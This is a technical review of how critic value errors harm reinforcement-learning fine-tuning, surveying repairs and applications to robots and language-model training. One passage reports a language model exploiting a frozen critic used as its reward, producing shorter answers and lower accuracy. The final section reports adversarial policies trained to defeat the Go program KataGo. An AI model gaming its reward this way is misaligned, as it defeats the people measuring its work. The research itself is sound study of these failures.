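Whether fine-tuning is effective also depends on what else the agent could have done with those steps. In the study, every agent gets a total of 1.5 million steps on each of 12 tasks. A fine-tuned agent spends 800,000 steps learning with SAC, 200,000 collecting a dataset, 100,000 on validation and the last 400,000 on fine-tuning. A comparison agent spends all 1.5 million on SAC. A fine-tuned agent can therefore improve on its own starting score and still do worse than if it had never switched methods. By this standard, existing fine-tuning methods are generally ineffective, according to the study.

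The offline stage itself often did well. On one kitchen task, SAC scored 72 after 1.05 million steps, while a policy trained with IQL on the same experience scored 146. (SAC's score after 1.5 million steps counts as 100.) So a pretrained policy can be much better than the agent that collected its data and still be hard to improve.

Some of these scores are also very noisy. On another kitchen task, SAC averaged 211 after 1.05 million steps and 100 after 1.1 million, with standard errors above 100 both times. With this much variation, a difference between two methods at a single point in training may mean little.

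### When value errors do harm

The evidence supports the claim that the critic is one cause of the drop, but not that it is the only cause. The table lists the conditions that make harm more or less likely and shows which ones researchers have tested.

| Condition | Likely effect of value errors | Tested or inferred? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers remove the old data | More harm | Tested for the drop, inferred for the critic's share of it | Performance fell further as Zhou and colleagues used less old data, but Islam and colleagues traced part of the harm to imitation |
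| The policy follows the critic without other constraints | More harm | Tested | Performance fell to zero when Islam and colleagues removed the link to the frozen flow model |
| Fine-tuning tries actions missing from the data | More harm | Inferred | Dong and colleagues got better results with more varied actions, but the whole agent trained on them |
| Values are far below the true returns | More harm | Partly tested | In *Critic-Free Pretraining*, training that lowered the values also made fine-tuning worse |
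| The agent no longer uses the pretrained critic | No new harm | Inferred from how the agent works | The old estimates can't affect any further update or choice |
| The policy stays close to its pretrained behaviour | Less harm | Tested, with exceptions | de Lara and Shkurti avoided the drop in some tasks by fine-tuning with TD3+BC |
| The agent has enough time to recover | Temporary harm | Tested, with exceptions | IQL recovered on hopper, but some kitchen agents without old data never did |

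Several of these conditions can offset one another. A critic whose values are all 50 too low may do no damage while it is only used to choose among a frozen policy's proposals, but it could quickly mislead an unconstrained policy that is trained without old data.

Staying close to familiar behaviour can hurt performance too. De Lara and Shkurti's agents often ended with lower scores when fine-tuned with TD3+BC, and SMAC agents gradually got worse on two tasks because the imitation term kept pulling them towards mediocre recorded actions. The constraint also has to keep the agent close to the right behaviour. The old data or a frozen copy of the policy can provide a stable reference, but imitating only new experience can cause the collapse that the constraint was meant to prevent.

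A team with a simulator can run the critic comparison on its own agent by fine-tuning two copies of the same policy, one with the pretrained critic and one with a fresh critic. If only the copy with the pretrained critic gets worse, that critic is the likely cause. If both copies get worse, the result is harder to interpret, because a fresh critic can also harm the policy. The team could then repeat the run with one change at a time, either turning off imitation of new experience or restoring the old data.

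## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Earlier sections covered four repairs for an agent that scores well but has poor value estimates: discarding the critic, recalibrating its output, training it on the experience of several policies, and constraining its slope, as SMAC does. A team can also change the pretraining method, rebuild the critic before fine-tuning, or change fine-tuning itself. Some of these repairs make the values more accurate, while others only limit the harm that wrong values can do.

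### Adding a floor during pretraining

CQL's penalty can keep lowering the values of the policy's actions long after they fall below what any sensible policy would earn. Nakamoto and colleagues changed one line of CQL to stop this. In Cal-QL, the penalty is

α × (average of max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s)) over the policy's actions − average of Q(s, a) over the dataset's actions)

where V^μ(s) is the expected return of the policy that produced the data. As long as Q is above V^μ, this works exactly like CQL's penalty. Once Q falls below V^μ, the maximum equals V^μ, which doesn't depend on the critic, so the penalty stops pushing Q down.

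In the earlier example, Critic B valued three actions at −40, −42 and −48 when their true returns were 10, 8 and 2. Suppose the recorded behaviour earned 6 on average, so the floor kept the first action's estimate at 6 instead of −40. If the agent then tries the third action and earns 2, that action's estimate moves towards 2 and stays below the first action's 6.

The floor gives less protection against the second action, which earns 8. If that action's estimate starts at −42 and moves halfway to 8 with each try, it passes 6 on the fifth try. The policy then switches to the second action, unless the agent has meanwhile tried the first action and raised that action's estimate. The switch lowers the score only from 10 to 8, not to 2.

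Nakamoto and colleagues' analysis explains why the loss is limited. It splits the gap between the optimal return V* and the policy's return V^π into two parts:

V* − V^π = (V* − highest estimate) + (highest estimate − V^π)

When critic B switched to the third action, its highest estimate was −23, so the two parts of the loss were 33 and −25, which add up to 8. With a floor of 6, the first part is at most 10 − 6 = 4. If pessimism also keeps the highest estimate at or below the policy's true return, the second part is zero or negative, so the total loss is at most 4.

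In practice, the temporal-difference loss can still pull a value below the floor. Nakamoto and colleagues found that the floor held on average over the states in the dataset.

Cal-QL was tested on 11 tasks in AntMaze, the simulated kitchen, the robot hand and the pick-and-place environment. It had the best final score, or tied for it, on nine and came within two points of the best on the other two. The table shows averages over all 11 tasks. The shortfall during fine-tuning is on the same scale as before, where 1 is the worst result.

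| Method | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |

The floor mattered most when the data were narrow. On the AntMaze dataset with one fixed route, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. On the diverse AntMaze dataset, the critic's values almost never reached the floor, and the two methods performed about equally well.

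Cal-QL needs no extra interaction, but a team that already has a pretrained agent has to repeat the pretraining. The method also requires the returns of the recorded behaviour, which are easiest to obtain when the recorded episodes run to a natural end. The agent can also start with a lower score. On one kitchen task, Cal-QL scored 38 before fine-tuning and 80 after, while CQL scored 56 before and 50 after.

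The floor doesn't cover states that the agent first reaches during fine-tuning, so Cal-QL can still lose performance when the old data are gone. Its pessimism also slows learning. Zhou and colleagues gave two agents the same pretrained networks and the same amount of initial experience, then fine-tuned one with Cal-QL and the other with SAC. The SAC agent learned much faster.

### Warming up with the frozen policy

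WSRL, Zhou and colleagues' warm-start method, adds a short stage between pretraining and fine-tuning:

1. Run the pretrained policy for 5,000 steps without changing it, and store the experience.
2. Start fine-tuning from the pretrained policy and critic, using only this experience and what the agent collects afterwards.
3. Train both with SAC, without a pessimism penalty. Zhou and colleagues used ten critics and four critic updates per environment step.

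In a kitchen task with episodes of up to 280 steps, the warm-up takes about 18 full-length episodes. The frozen policy mostly visits states like those in the old data, where the critic's values are less pessimistic. The first updates therefore use more reasonable targets, which should prevent the downward spiral described earlier.

On the seven tasks in the main comparison, WSRL clearly outperformed CQL, IQL and Cal-QL when none of them kept the old data. It was usually as good as or better than versions of these methods that did keep it, even when they had the same number of critics and updates. Zhou and colleagues also varied what the agent had in storage when fine-tuning began:

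| Initial experience | Result compared with the standard warm-up |
|---|---|
| None | Worse, or much less consistent, on three tasks |
| Random actions | Much worse on two kitchen tasks |
| 5,000 random transitions from the old data | Similar on robot-hand tasks, slightly worse in the kitchen, much worse in AntMaze |
| 1,000 steps from the frozen policy | Sometimes unstable or lower in the end |
| 20,000 steps from the frozen policy | Slower improvement on one kitchen task |
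| The whole old dataset | No better on average, and sometimes slightly slower |

These results suggest that the experience has to be relevant to what the policy will do next. If the warm-up helped only by preventing the networks from overfitting to a few early episodes, random actions should have helped too.

Zhou and colleagues also examined the critic's value estimates in one of the large AntMaze tasks. With the warm-up, the estimates didn't become extremely low, and the temporal-difference error on the old data stayed small. These results show that the critic was more stable, but not that its values were accurate.

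WSRL's score still fell when fine-tuning began, but it soon recovered. Zhou and colleagues tried freezing the policy for 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic trained, but the score still fell once the policy started to change, possibly because a frozen policy provides little information about other actions, so the critic can still be wrong about the actions the policy takes next.

WSRL also depends on good pretraining. It failed completely on a robot-hand task where the pretrained policy almost never succeeded. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training from scratch may be better in such cases, because a badly pretrained network may be harder to retrain.

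In a peg-insertion task on a real robot arm, WSRL raised the number of successes from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A method that started from scratch with the same recordings still had no successes after 50 minutes. The WSRL policy may still fail sometimes, since a policy with a true success rate of 86% would succeed in all 20 trials about 5% of the time.

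### Rebuilding the critic from the policy

If the policy is good and the critic isn't, a team can use the policy to build a new critic. Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, base this on a property of SAC. Because SAC rewards random behaviour as well as return, its optimal policy doesn't always take the best action. If the weight on randomness is 1, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Yu and Zhang reverse this relationship, discard the old critic and set

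Q(s, a) = log π₀(a|s) + Z(s)

where π₀ is the pretrained policy and Z(s) is a number for each state, which they fit to the old data by temporal-difference learning.

Suppose the pretrained policy in the three-action example takes the actions 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, and Z(s) is 10. The new critic's values are then about 9.8, 7.7 and 7.7. The third action's true return is 2, so its estimate is nearly 6 too high. But the policy that SAC would learn from these values is the pretrained policy, so they give no reason to change it in the first updates, whether or not it is right.

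During fine-tuning, Yu and Zhang keep the pretrained policy's log-probability, log π₀(a|s), fixed and replace the state-only term Z(s) with a network that can also depend on the action, so new experience can correct the values. The fixed term still favours actions the pretrained policy would take.

Across 15 locomotion datasets with five runs each, the new method raised the average score from 65 to 83 over 100,000 steps. Ordinary SAC, starting from the same pretrained policies but with their original critics, lowered it from 65 to 60. On expert recordings of hopper, ordinary SAC's score fell from 111 to 28, while the new method's stayed at 110. The strongest competing method, a form of CQL that chooses old data differently, went from 69 to 82, so part of the new method's larger gain came from its lower starting score.

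Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the original critic causes harm. Yu and Zhang kept the critic fixed and updated only the policy, using states recorded by a random policy in hopper. The agent's score dropped with the original critic but stayed near its starting level with the rebuilt one. When they repeated this with an agent pretrained by CQL, rebuilding the critic slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

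The repair needs no extra interaction with the environment. It worked about equally well whether or not the old data was kept during fine-tuning, averaging 93.9 with the data and 93.5 without it on the nine datasets where Yu and Zhang compared the two. It needs a policy that outputs probabilities, which rules out TD3+BC. It also assumes that the policy's preferences among actions are trustworthy, so it would preserve bad preferences as well as good ones.

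### Estimating the values again before fine-tuning

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, try to correct the scale of the values first and only then bring them into line with the policy. In the version for SAC, the repair has three steps:

1. Train a critic on the old data to evaluate the frozen policy by fitted Q evaluation (FQE), without pessimism.
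2. Keep the estimate for the policy's preferred action, and lower any other estimate that is too high to be consistent with the policy's probabilities.
3. During fine-tuning, penalise the policy for moving away from the best version found so far.

Suppose FQE gives the three actions values of 10, 8 and 13, and the policy again takes them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. With a weight of 1 on randomness, an action taken one-eighth as often as the preferred one should have a value at least log 8 ≈ 2.1 lower. The second step therefore lowers the other two estimates to about 7.9. This removes the false preference for the third action, although its estimate is still nearly 6 too high.

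Luo and colleagues found that the first step wasn't enough on its own. When they trained a policy against the new FQE critic, the policy's performance dropped sharply and didn't recover, whether or not the critic kept learning. Performance stayed stable when they added the second step. So a critic trained without pessimism can still make the policy worse if it ranks actions wrongly.

The first step also relies on good coverage. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the policy reaches a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. After many rounds of FQE, the guaranteed limit on the value error is roughly

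√(Cε) / (1 − γ)

where ε depends on the amount of data and how well the network can represent the values. With γ = 0.99, even √(Cε) = 0.1 allows an error of 10. If the policy does something that never appears in the data, C is infinite and there is no guarantee at all.

Luo and colleagues adapted the approach to SAC, TD3 and PPO, so it also works with policies that output a single action. Over 200,000 steps of fine-tuning on two small AntMaze tasks, the PPO version improved from 77 to 98 on one and from 56 to 86 on the other, while Cal-QL improved from 81 to 97 and from 24 to 71. On the locomotion tasks, a method with a large ensemble of critics sometimes finished higher, but its performance often dropped a lot first.

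Rebuilding the critic takes extra computing time but no new interaction. The third step requires the team to test the policy regularly to know which version is best. These tests are quick in a simulator, but on a physical robot they could take much of the available time.

### Changing how the critic learns during fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues leave the pretrained critic in place and try to correct it faster. They make ten updates after each environment step instead of one, and they add random noise ε to the next action in the critic's target. Leaving out SAC's bonus for random behaviour, the target becomes

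y = r + γQ̄(s′, a′ + ε)

The noise helps when the critic has a narrow, false peak. Suppose it assigns 20 to the policy's action but 8 to the actions around it. If the noisy action lands on the peak a quarter of the time, the average value in the target is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 8 = 11, much closer to the surrounding value of 8. But noise also flattens real peaks. If a grasp succeeds only when the gripper closes in exactly the right place, the target will underestimate the grasp's value.

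Zhang and colleagues' agents raised their average score from 76 to 99 in 100,000 steps, across the same 12 locomotion datasets as in the earlier comparison. The best competing methods rose from 48 to 76 and from 46 to 76. The competing methods gained more, so the comparison doesn't establish that Zhang and colleagues' agents learned faster, although agents that start higher also have less room to improve.

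The amount of noise mattered a great deal on Walker2d data from a random policy:

| Size of the noise | Score, random data | Average score, other three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 94 |
| 0.15 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 63 | 106 |
| 0.45 | 23 | 102 |

A team without a simulator would have trouble finding the right setting. The method needs no extra interaction, but it requires the old data and about ten times as many updates as standard training.

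*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* keeps the old critic and adds a second one. The method, OPT, first collects experience with the frozen policy. It then trains the new critic on both old and new data, choosing parameters that still fit the new experience after a further update on the old data. During fine-tuning, the policy maximises a weighted average:

(1 − κ) × old critic's value + κ × new critic's value

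Critic D, from the earlier example, valued the three actions at 9, 8 and 10, so it wrongly ranked the third highest. Suppose a new critic values them at 10, 8 and 4. With κ = 0.5, the combined values are 9.5, 8 and 7, which is the right order. With κ = 0.1, they are 9.1, 8 and 9.4, so the third action is still wrongly ranked highest. Both critics continue to learn during fine-tuning, so OPT may correct the old values as well as reduce their influence.

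The second critic needs its own training before the policy uses it. According to the paper, adding a randomly initialised critic often disrupted the policy early in fine-tuning. On nine locomotion datasets, TD3 with OPT averaged 104, compared with 84 for TD3 alone. Nearly half of the difference came from one dataset, Walker2d with random data, where adding OPT raised the score from almost zero to 88. The paper reports an average improvement of 30% over two base algorithms across locomotion, AntMaze and robot-hand tasks.

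### Handing over control gradually

A team can also limit the damage without repairing the critic. In the Jump-Start method, a frozen copy of the pretrained policy controls the first part of every episode, and the policy in training takes over near the end. The handover moves earlier as training progresses. A mistake at the start can lead the agent into unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode, so a mistake in the last few steps usually does less harm.

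It is hard to know how quickly to move the handover. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, give the example of an agent that controls a hospital's heating, where nobody could test different schedules on the patients. Their method, Automatic Jump-Start, uses a running estimate of performance to select which policy to follow at each step. They report that it performed about as well as Jump-Start with a carefully tuned schedule and significantly reduced performance drops compared with existing methods.

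Their experiments also show what a team may give up by avoiding a drop. They measured the drop as

(lowest return during fine-tuning − return before fine-tuning) / return before fine-tuning

so an agent that falls from 80 to 40 has a drop of −50%. SAC had by far the largest drops but also the largest improvements. In two of three locomotion tasks, its performance fell to nearly the level of a random policy before it recovered. Three offline methods, InAC, IQL and AWAC, mostly avoided large drops but learned slowly, and SAC eventually overtook them by a wide margin in some tasks. The advantage depended on the starting point. InAC was the more stable choice when the policy was already close to optimal, while SAC did better when the policy had more to learn.

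Wang and colleagues attribute SAC's drops mainly to overestimation. Pretraining with InAC limits the values of unfamiliar actions in recorded states, but it leaves the values of unfamiliar states arbitrary, and some will be too high. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, SAC's policy had shifted towards actions that the pretrained critic rated highly but the pretrained policy had avoided. Zhou and colleagues blamed underestimation, but most of their agents were pretrained with pessimistic methods. Gradual handover could help in both cases, because it limits how much the agent relies on the critic's estimates before it has new experience.

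Discarding the pretrained critic also slows learning when that critic has useful information. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison without old data, a version of Jump-Start did as well as WSRL on the robot-hand tasks but significantly worse on the AntMaze and kitchen tasks. They suggest that WSRL did better because it also used the pretrained critic.

### Did the values improve?

In most of these papers, a repair is judged by the agent's return, which can improve even if the value estimates don't. The table shows how each repair affects the value estimates and what other evidence the papers give.

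| Repair | Extra interaction before fine-tuning | Effect on the values | Evidence about the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | None | Keeps them from falling too low | Average estimates on the dataset |
| WSRL | 5,000 steps | Corrects them with new experience | Average estimates and temporal-difference error |
| Yu and Zhang's alignment | None | Replaces them with values that match the policy | Agreement with the policy |
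| Luo and colleagues' reconstruction | None | Estimates them again, then lowers some | None in the main experiments |
| Zhang and colleagues' updates | None | Smooths them and corrects them faster | Ranking accuracy |
| OPT | Some steps with the frozen policy | Adds a second set of estimates | Bias relative to a near-optimal agent |
| Automatic Jump-Start | None | Limits their influence | The method targets the drop in return |

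Of the checks in the last column, only the one by Zhang and colleagues compares a repaired critic's estimates with the returns its policy earned. The ranking generally improved, but they didn't report whether the overestimation and underestimation they had found earlier also shrank.

This gap may not matter to a team that only wants a better policy. That team can choose a repair based on whether it can repeat pretraining, whether it still has the old data, and how large a drop in performance it can tolerate. A team that also wants to use the critic's predictions needs to audit the values again after the repair. This is especially important with Yu and Zhang's method, because the differences between actions in the rebuilt critic come from the policy's probabilities, not from measured returns.

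## Does the problem also arise in language models and in agents that use values at run time?

Language models and agents that use values at run time can both perform well with unreliable value estimates, but the errors do harm in different ways. A robot that uses a frozen critic to choose its actions may repeat a mistake for as long as it operates, because the critic is no longer being corrected by training. In language models, critics tend to be better at predicting which problems a model will solve than at judging which steps bring it closer to a solution.

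### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Researchers call it best-of-N selection when an agent takes the highest-valued of N proposed actions.

Suppose eight proposed actions all have a true value of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As in the earlier example with three equally good actions, the highest estimate tends to be too high even though the errors average zero. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analyses the same effect in scores on AI leaderboards. It shows that the highest of N such estimates exceeds the average estimate by an expected

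∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

where F(x) is the probability that a single estimate is at most x. For N = 8, the integral is about 1.42, so the critic's estimate for the chosen action averages about 11.42, although the action is worth 10.

| Number of candidates | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 |

The overestimate grows slowly. It never exceeds √(2 log N), a limit given in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

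In this example the choice itself costs nothing, because all eight actions are equally good. When the actions differ, selection brings a real gain, but the critic's estimates exaggerate it. If the true values are also normally distributed, a result in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) implies that the real share of the apparent gain is

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

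If the true values and the estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the candidate with the highest estimate out of eight appears to be 2.0 better than average but is really only 1.0 better. If the true values have a standard deviation of just 0.1, the apparent gain is 1.4 and the real gain is about 0.01. This second case occurs when a policy proposes eight nearly identical actions.

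In this model, adding candidates never makes the choice worse on average, because the errors are the same size for every action. Real critics are often less accurate for unusual actions. Suppose one candidate in 20 is an unusual action that will fail, and the critic always gives it the highest value. An agent that considers a single candidate picks such an action 5% of the time. This rises to 34% with eight candidates and 81% with 32.

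### Robots that choose among candidate actions

*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) reports this kind of collapse in a robot policy called MolmoAct2. As the number of candidate actions grew, the critic predicted a steadily larger advantage for the chosen action over the average candidate, but the success rate fell sharply. On every task the robot ever completed, four candidates worked at least as well as any other number tested. The same critic was useful when it only made small corrections to the policy's own action. The paper concludes that choosing among many independent samples favours rare actions whose values are overestimated.

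More candidates can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), success on four simulated tasks generally rose as the number of candidates increased from 2 to 32. But 32 candidates did only marginally better than 8 or 16, and took about 3.5 times as long as a single sample. The safe number of candidates depends on the critic and the policy, so a team has to measure it.

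The effect of using a critic to select actions can also change as the policy improves. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) tested selection among eight candidate actions on three successive versions of a robot policy. Selection raised the earliest version's performance nearly to the level of the next one, but made both later versions worse. The report attributes this to selection mainly adding exploration, which can harm a policy that has almost finished learning. The test also sampled actions with extra randomness, so some of the decline may have come from worse candidates rather than from the critic's choices.

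Training the critic on relevant outcomes should help. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that extra samples are useful only if the system can identify the best one. Its selector learns from earlier runs of the same frozen policy, so the training data contain the kinds of actions it will compare.

Another option is to give the critic fewer choices. *SWAP* (2026) uses a critic trained with IQL to choose which of several robot policies acts next, and chooses again after each short sequence of actions. It scores each policy with the lower of two value estimates. With three options and the normal errors assumed above, the average overestimate from selection would be 0.85, versus 2.07 with 32.

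Selection by a frozen critic resembles the start of fine-tuning, when a policy shifts towards actions that the critic overrates. But during fine-tuning the agent tries those actions and the critic can learn from the results, whereas a frozen critic will overrate the same action every time the situation recurs. A uniform shift in the values, by contrast, can ruin fine-tuning but never affects a frozen critic's choices.

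### Why stopping a robot requires the right scale

To choose between actions, an agent only needs to rank them correctly. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) describes a method that needs no estimate of return. A video model predicts the outcome of each candidate movement, and a vision-language model compares the predictions.

A rule that stops the robot when the predicted value falls below a fixed threshold also needs predictions on the correct scale. If the critic predicts 0.50 for an action that succeeds only 10% of the time, a rule with a threshold of 0.20 will let the robot continue, even though it will probably fail.

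Selection can cause the same problem even if the critic has no average bias. Suppose eight candidate actions each have a 0.10 chance of success, and the critic's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate averages 0.10 + 1.42 × 0.10 ≈ 0.24, so the robot will usually continue. A separate critic could check the chosen action. If its errors are independent of the first critic's, its estimate will average 0.10, because it wasn't used to choose the action. But critics trained on the same data often share errors, which would weaken this check.

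Some developers train a separate output for each use. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) describes a network that takes video of a robot and produces two signals for every frame. One is a smooth value estimate that helps train the policy, and the other is a sharper, binary signal that detects mistakes as they happen. A person marks the stage where each failure began, because a single success or failure label for a whole episode doesn't show when it went wrong.

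A better warning signal doesn't necessarily come with a better policy. *CalVLA* (2026) used task outcomes to train a robot policy's confidence in its own actions. This confidence distinguished failures from successes better than several alternatives, though not clearly better than a simple linear predictor. The robot's average success rate fell. Risk signals can also be wrong. Prasad found that rollouts refuted most of the strongest risk predictions in a set of game-playing agents.

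### What a language model's critic predicts

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. In mathematics training, the reward usually arrives only at the end and depends on whether the answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no discounting, the value of a partly written solution is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer.

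An auditor can test such a critic without a simulator by giving the model the partial solution again and sampling many continuations. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this in *VinePPO* for models that they were training with PPO on mathematics problems. They sampled 256 continuations from each intermediate step, enough to estimate the probability of success with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

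The critics looked good by the usual measure, explained variance:

1 − variance of (return − prediction) / variance of return

This ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect. In the detailed tests of their largest model, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so little more often than the one time in five expected by chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps vary more and resemble the training data less.

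These findings are compatible because problems differ greatly in difficulty, while most steps barely change the chance of solving a given problem. A critic that distinguishes hard problems from easy ones can explain most of the variance in returns without identifying which step to take. Moghaddasi's wildfire critics, described earlier, also predicted returns well but assigned very inaccurate credit to individual actions.

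Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with averages over sampled continuations, normally nine per step, and left the rest of PPO unchanged. This is close to the test proposed earlier, training the same policy with more accurate values. The new method was more accurate than PPO on two mathematics datasets with two models. It reached PPO's best accuracy up to three times faster, even though each round of training took longer. So inaccurate values had been slowing the models' improvement.

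Later work suggests that this weakness can be avoided. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared ordinary critics with generative ones, which write text to produce their estimates. The generative critics had much lower errors at every model size, and training with one led to better policies. *S3AC* (2026) found that a critic with 35 billion parameters gave higher values to problems on which the model's measured returns were higher. That test compares whole problems, so it doesn't establish that the critic can compare steps within a problem.

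*TPPO* (2026) describes a way to check a critic by comparing its values with the success rates of sampled continuations. If the value rises between two points in a solution while the success rate falls, the critic will rank those points in the wrong order when it assigns credit. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) explains why collecting more rollouts won't necessarily fix such mistakes. If the critic's scores can be biased by up to B, it may still rank two actions in the wrong order when their true values differ by less than 2B.

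### A good model with a badly initialised critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found a failure that closely resembles the drop at the start of fine-tuning. When they used PPO to train a language model that could already write long solutions, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

Developers often initialise a language model's critic from a reward model, a network trained to score finished responses. A reward model tends to give unfinished text low scores, so the critic's values rise as a response gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good. In PPO, a rise in value counts as evidence that the preceding tokens were helpful.

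Suppose the value rises by 0.01 with every token. PPO calculates a token's advantage by adding up the later changes in value, and in this experiment each change counted 0.95 times as much as the one before it. Ignoring the final reward, a token 100 places from the end gets an advantage of about 0.20, while one five places from the end gets about 0.05. Early tokens therefore get higher advantages than late ones regardless of what they contain, and the model learns to write less.

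Yuan and colleagues made two changes, and called the result VC-PPO:

1. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic on the actual outcomes before the policy began to learn.
2. During training, they kept using full outcomes as the critic's targets. With the usual weighting, only 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6% of the final reward would reach a token 100 places earlier.

They tested the method on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students.

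| Method | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO (both changes) | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8% |

Pretraining the critic helped far more here than in Dong and colleagues' robot experiments. One likely reason is that the critic PPO otherwise started with was wrong in a consistent, harmful direction, whereas Dong and colleagues compared pretrained critics with random ones. The training data also differed, since the language model's critic learned from the policy's own responses, both right and wrong, while the robot critics had few demonstrations and often no failures to learn from.

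The benefit may not last. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, VC-PPO's lead shrank during training, and it finished only slightly ahead of methods without a critic.

### When ranking improves but a threshold fails

Developers usually discard a language model's critic after training. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept one and used it to train the model further. They first trained a four-billion-parameter model and its critic on about 563,000 responses to mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. They then froze the critic, which takes a complete or partial response and predicts the probability that the answer will be correct.

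The frozen critic provides the reward for each response, serves as the baseline for calculating advantages, and estimates whether responses that reached the length limit would have succeeded. The reward is 1 if the critic's final prediction, adjusted for the response's length, is above about 0.52, and 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues also examined earlier versions of the critic, using the same sets of responses for each version. Between training steps 200 and 300, its ranking improved but its scale got worse.

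| Measure | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of correct above incorrect responses (AUC) | 0.923 | 0.930 |
| The same, among responses to one problem | 0.776 | 0.789 |
| Predictions outside the range 0 to 1 | 4% | 56% |
| Best threshold | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| Precision at the fixed threshold of 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Precision is the share of responses above the threshold that are correct. At step 200, four in five were correct. At step 300, just over half were, although the critic had become slightly better at ranking correct responses above incorrect ones. A team therefore can't reuse a threshold with another version of a critic without checking it. These results don't show a failure in the system that Li and colleagues used, because the threshold had been fitted to the step-800 critic.

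Explained variance rose from 0.46 to 0.52 over the same period, so it would not have revealed the problem. Adding a constant to every prediction leaves explained variance unchanged but can push the predicted values of many wrong responses above a threshold.

A threshold can also become outdated when only the policy changes. During the later training, the frozen critic's ranking did not get significantly worse in the runs that stayed stable, but the best threshold moved between 0.33 and 0.64. By step 300, the share of responses the reward accepted was about 5 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, compared with at most 1 point higher at the start.

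As in Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests, the critic was best at recognising difficult problems. After 256 tokens, its AUC was 0.958 (0.5 is chance) across all responses, but only 0.526 among responses to the same problem. The AUC among responses to the same problem rose to 0.836 after 4,096 tokens. An operator could therefore use an early prediction to decide which problems need help, but not to decide which of several attempts at a problem to stop.

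Using the critic as a reward also rewarded the model for exploiting the critic's errors. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic scored shorter ones higher. In an earlier experiment, Li and colleagues used the critic's unadjusted predictions as the reward. Within 100 steps, responses became 73% shorter, test accuracy fell by 17 points, and the gap between the average prediction and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70.

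With the length adjustment but no threshold, accuracy on AIME problems in one run rose from about 21% to a peak of 29%, above ordinary PPO's peak of 25%, but later fell to 16%. The threshold prevented this decline because a response earns nothing extra for scoring far above it. With both adjustments, the model averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for PPO with checked answers. Both started at 40.0%, so this is limited evidence that the critic can replace the answer checker.

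Li and colleagues dispute the view that critics make this kind of training unstable. When they updated the model several times on each batch of responses, 23 of 29 runs failed, but with one update per batch, only 8 of 45 did. The runs also differed in batch size and reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of updates. Still, these results, like the robot experiments where imitation eroded the policy, are a reason to check the policy's training before blaming the critic.

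### Confident mistakes by a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, yet it lost to human amateurs.

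In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. The estimate then reversed suddenly, often one move before the decisive loss. This error is more serious than critic B's uniform shift in the earlier example, because KataGo's search uses these estimates to compare moves.

KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when examining ten million possibilities per move. A deeper search can find a loss a few moves away, but it still depends on the network's estimates for the positions where it stops.

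KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and its ordinary games did little to correct its estimates for these unusual positions. Its developers later added examples of these positions to its training. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against one of the new versions. But after the opponent was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was searching more deeply.

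In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on such positions, alternating between training an attacker and a defender, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. After nine rounds of the alternating method, a new opponent trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender won 81% of games against it at one search setting. Most of the successful new attacks exploited variations of the original weakness.

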